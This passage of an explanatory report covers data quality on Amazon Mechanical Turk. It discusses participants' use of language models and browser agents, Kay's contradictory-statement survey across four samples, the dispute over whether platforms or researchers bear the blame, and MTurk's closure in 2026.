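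They found nobody using a browser agent, a program that operates web pages by itself. Agents matter more than chat programs for choice tasks because they can read two answers and click one without the worker copying anything. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) reports a test in which nine agents each worked through a survey 40 times without human help, in January and February 2026. The researchers had earlier given the same survey to 3,242 people on Prolific.

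Evidence that many participants use agents is lacking, at least on Prolific. According to *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), another study compared Prolific participants with 240 agent runs. In that study, 98% of the participants passed a video attention check, compared with 17% of the agents, and almost no participants had the internet addresses typical of agents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated but Routinely Approved* (2026) gives its main findings in its title, and routine approval would be one more reason not to rely on approval rates.

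### Contradictory answers in surveys

MTurk data could also be very poor for reasons unrelated to language models. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, asked people how much they agreed with 27 pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". If people read the statements, those who agree more with one should agree less with the other, so the answers to each pair should be negatively correlated.

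In 2024, Kay gave the survey to four US samples and paid every participant $1.15, or about $8 an hour. One sample came from Prolific and one from Connect, a recruitment site run by CloudResearch. The other two came from MTurk. One of these was open to any US worker, and the other required more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95%.

| Sample | People | Pairs with a significant negative correlation | Pairs with a significant positive correlation |
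|---|---|---|---|
| Connect | 100 | 21 of 27 | none |
| Prolific | 100 | 23 of 27 | none |
| MTurk, open | 400 | none | 26 of 27 |
| MTurk, with approval filter | 600 | none | 26 of 27 |

In both MTurk samples, the exception was a pair about being a Democrat or a Republican. Kay suspects people took more care with it because they thought their answer might qualify them for other studies.

Correlations between contradictory statements turn positive when enough people give similar answers to everything, for example by choosing "agree" all the way down the page. Random clicking would only bring the correlations towards zero. Suppose attentive people's answers to a pair have a correlation of −0.6, while everyone else gives both statements the same answer. If the two groups have the same average and spread, the overall correlation turns positive once the second group exceeds 37.5% of the sample.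 A positive correlation therefore doesn't mean that everyone was careless. When Kay looked at participants individually, 48% of the open MTurk sample and 43% of the filtered one tended to answer contradictory statements alike, compared with 1% on Connect and nobody on Prolific.

Attention checks improved the data but did not fix it. Kay removed anyone who answered faster than two seconds per item, gave the same response to more than half the survey in a row, or failed at least two of four items that told them which option to choose. This excluded 47% of the open MTurk sample, and 18 pairs still had a significant positive correlation. In the filtered sample, it excluded 61%, and seven pairs remained positive. Only the Democrat and Republican pair became significantly negative. Requesters had evidently been approving a lot of careless work, since the filtered sample had better approval records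 but lost more people to the checks.

Kay also asked participants whether they were a large language model. In the open MTurk sample, 37% said yes and another 27% answered "English". These participants probably misunderstood or did not read the question, so their answers can't be used to estimate how many responses were automated.

These are survey findings, and careless people might answer differently in a preference task. Someone who chooses "agree" throughout a survey might always click the left-hand answer, which would add only random noise if the requester shuffled the sides. Preference workers who had passed a test or whom the requester knew personally might also have been much better than the workers Kay sampled. But his results are strong evidence against relying on an approval filter and a few attention checks, at least on MTurk in 2024.

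### Whether the platform or the researcher was to blame

Kay concludes that the average MTurk dataset "simply cannot be trusted" and suggests a moratorium on MTurk studies. Cuskley and Sulik had earlier defended the platform in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers, Not Recruitment Platforms* (2024). They were replying to Webb and Tangney, two psychologists who reported in 2022 that only 14 of their 529 MTurk respondents (2.6%) were valid.

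Cuskley and Sulik point out that 329 of the 529 never took the survey, because they were ineligible or failed a quiz on the consent form. Of the 156 who remained after others dropped out, about 10% failed the attention checks, which is no worse than in laboratory studies. The survey could take 50 minutes, apparently paid about $6, and asked for at least 20 sentences of writing. Cuskley and Sulik argue that this design encourages people to hurry or give up.

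They compare MTurk to a newspaper's classified advertisements, which bring in applicants but do not vet them. They advise researchers to keep surveys short, pay at least $12 an hour, try the task on a few people first, and invite back only those who did well. Researchers can also pay a company such as CloudResearch to screen workers. These steps take time or money, and they consider MTurk a poor choice for anyone who expects data to be both cheap and fast.

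Their reply came out before Kay's paper and only partly answers it. Kay's survey paid $1.15, which at $8 an hour covers less than nine minutes, so it was not too long by their standards. The pay was below their minimum, but people on Connect and Prolific answered consistently for the same money, so low pay alone can't explain the difference. However, Kay did not try the careful recruitment that they recommend, and they too had warned that a high approval rate does not guarantee good data.

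The two positions therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. A researcher could get usable data from MTurk by finding good workers and keeping them, as the 2022 summarisation study did when it tested 200 people to find 12. Kay argues that this was no longer worth the effort when other sites did much of the screening themselves. He cites a 2023 comparison in which each high-quality respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific.

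### The closure

Amazon closed MTurk to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers could continue using it, but Amazon would add no new features, according to The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* (2026). On 25 August, Amazon posted a notice that the whole site would close, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Sunsets Crowd-Sourced Work Platform MTurk* (2026), and the site closed on 30 September. According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), the MTurk workforce also became unavailable that day in SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI, two Amazon services that companies used to order labels and human reviews. Requesters had until 30 October to award bonuses for finished work.

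In its notice, Amazon explained the closure of MTurk only by saying that it regularly evaluated its services and had made the decision after such an assessment. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* also notes the lack of a specific reason.

Workers described a long decline in MTurk. Krista Pawloski began working on the platform in 2008 and later helped to lead Turkopticon, an organisation where workers reviewed requesters and helped one another with suspended accounts. She told CNBC, according to PYMNTS, that Amazon seemed to put less into improving MTurk as competitors appeared, and that many workers moved to the competitors' sites. In her 2026 article for the magazine In These Times, *What the End of Amazon's MTurk Tells Us About Today's AI Race*, she writes that Amazon had been "quietly divesting for years". Kauffman accuses technology companies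 of building businesses on exploited workers and walking away when this no longer suits the companies.

None of these accounts shows that poor data caused the closure. The Decoder argues that workers' use of language models undermined MTurk's value as a source of human data, but doesn't present this as Amazon's reason. Competition is a plausible explanation, and bad data may have driven some customers to competitors, but Amazon has confirmed neither.

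Much of the work of training language models had already moved elsewhere. OpenAI was using Upwork and Scale AI by 2021, while Anthropic was still collecting most of its comparisons through MTurk. The Decoder reports that by 2026 AI companies tended to rely on specialised suppliers such as Scale AI and Surge AI, which provide vetted experts for difficult judgements. Pawloski names Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific among the companies that took MTurk's market share. According to TechRadar, some insurance and travel companies still used MTurk when Amazon announced the closure and had to look for replacements quickly.
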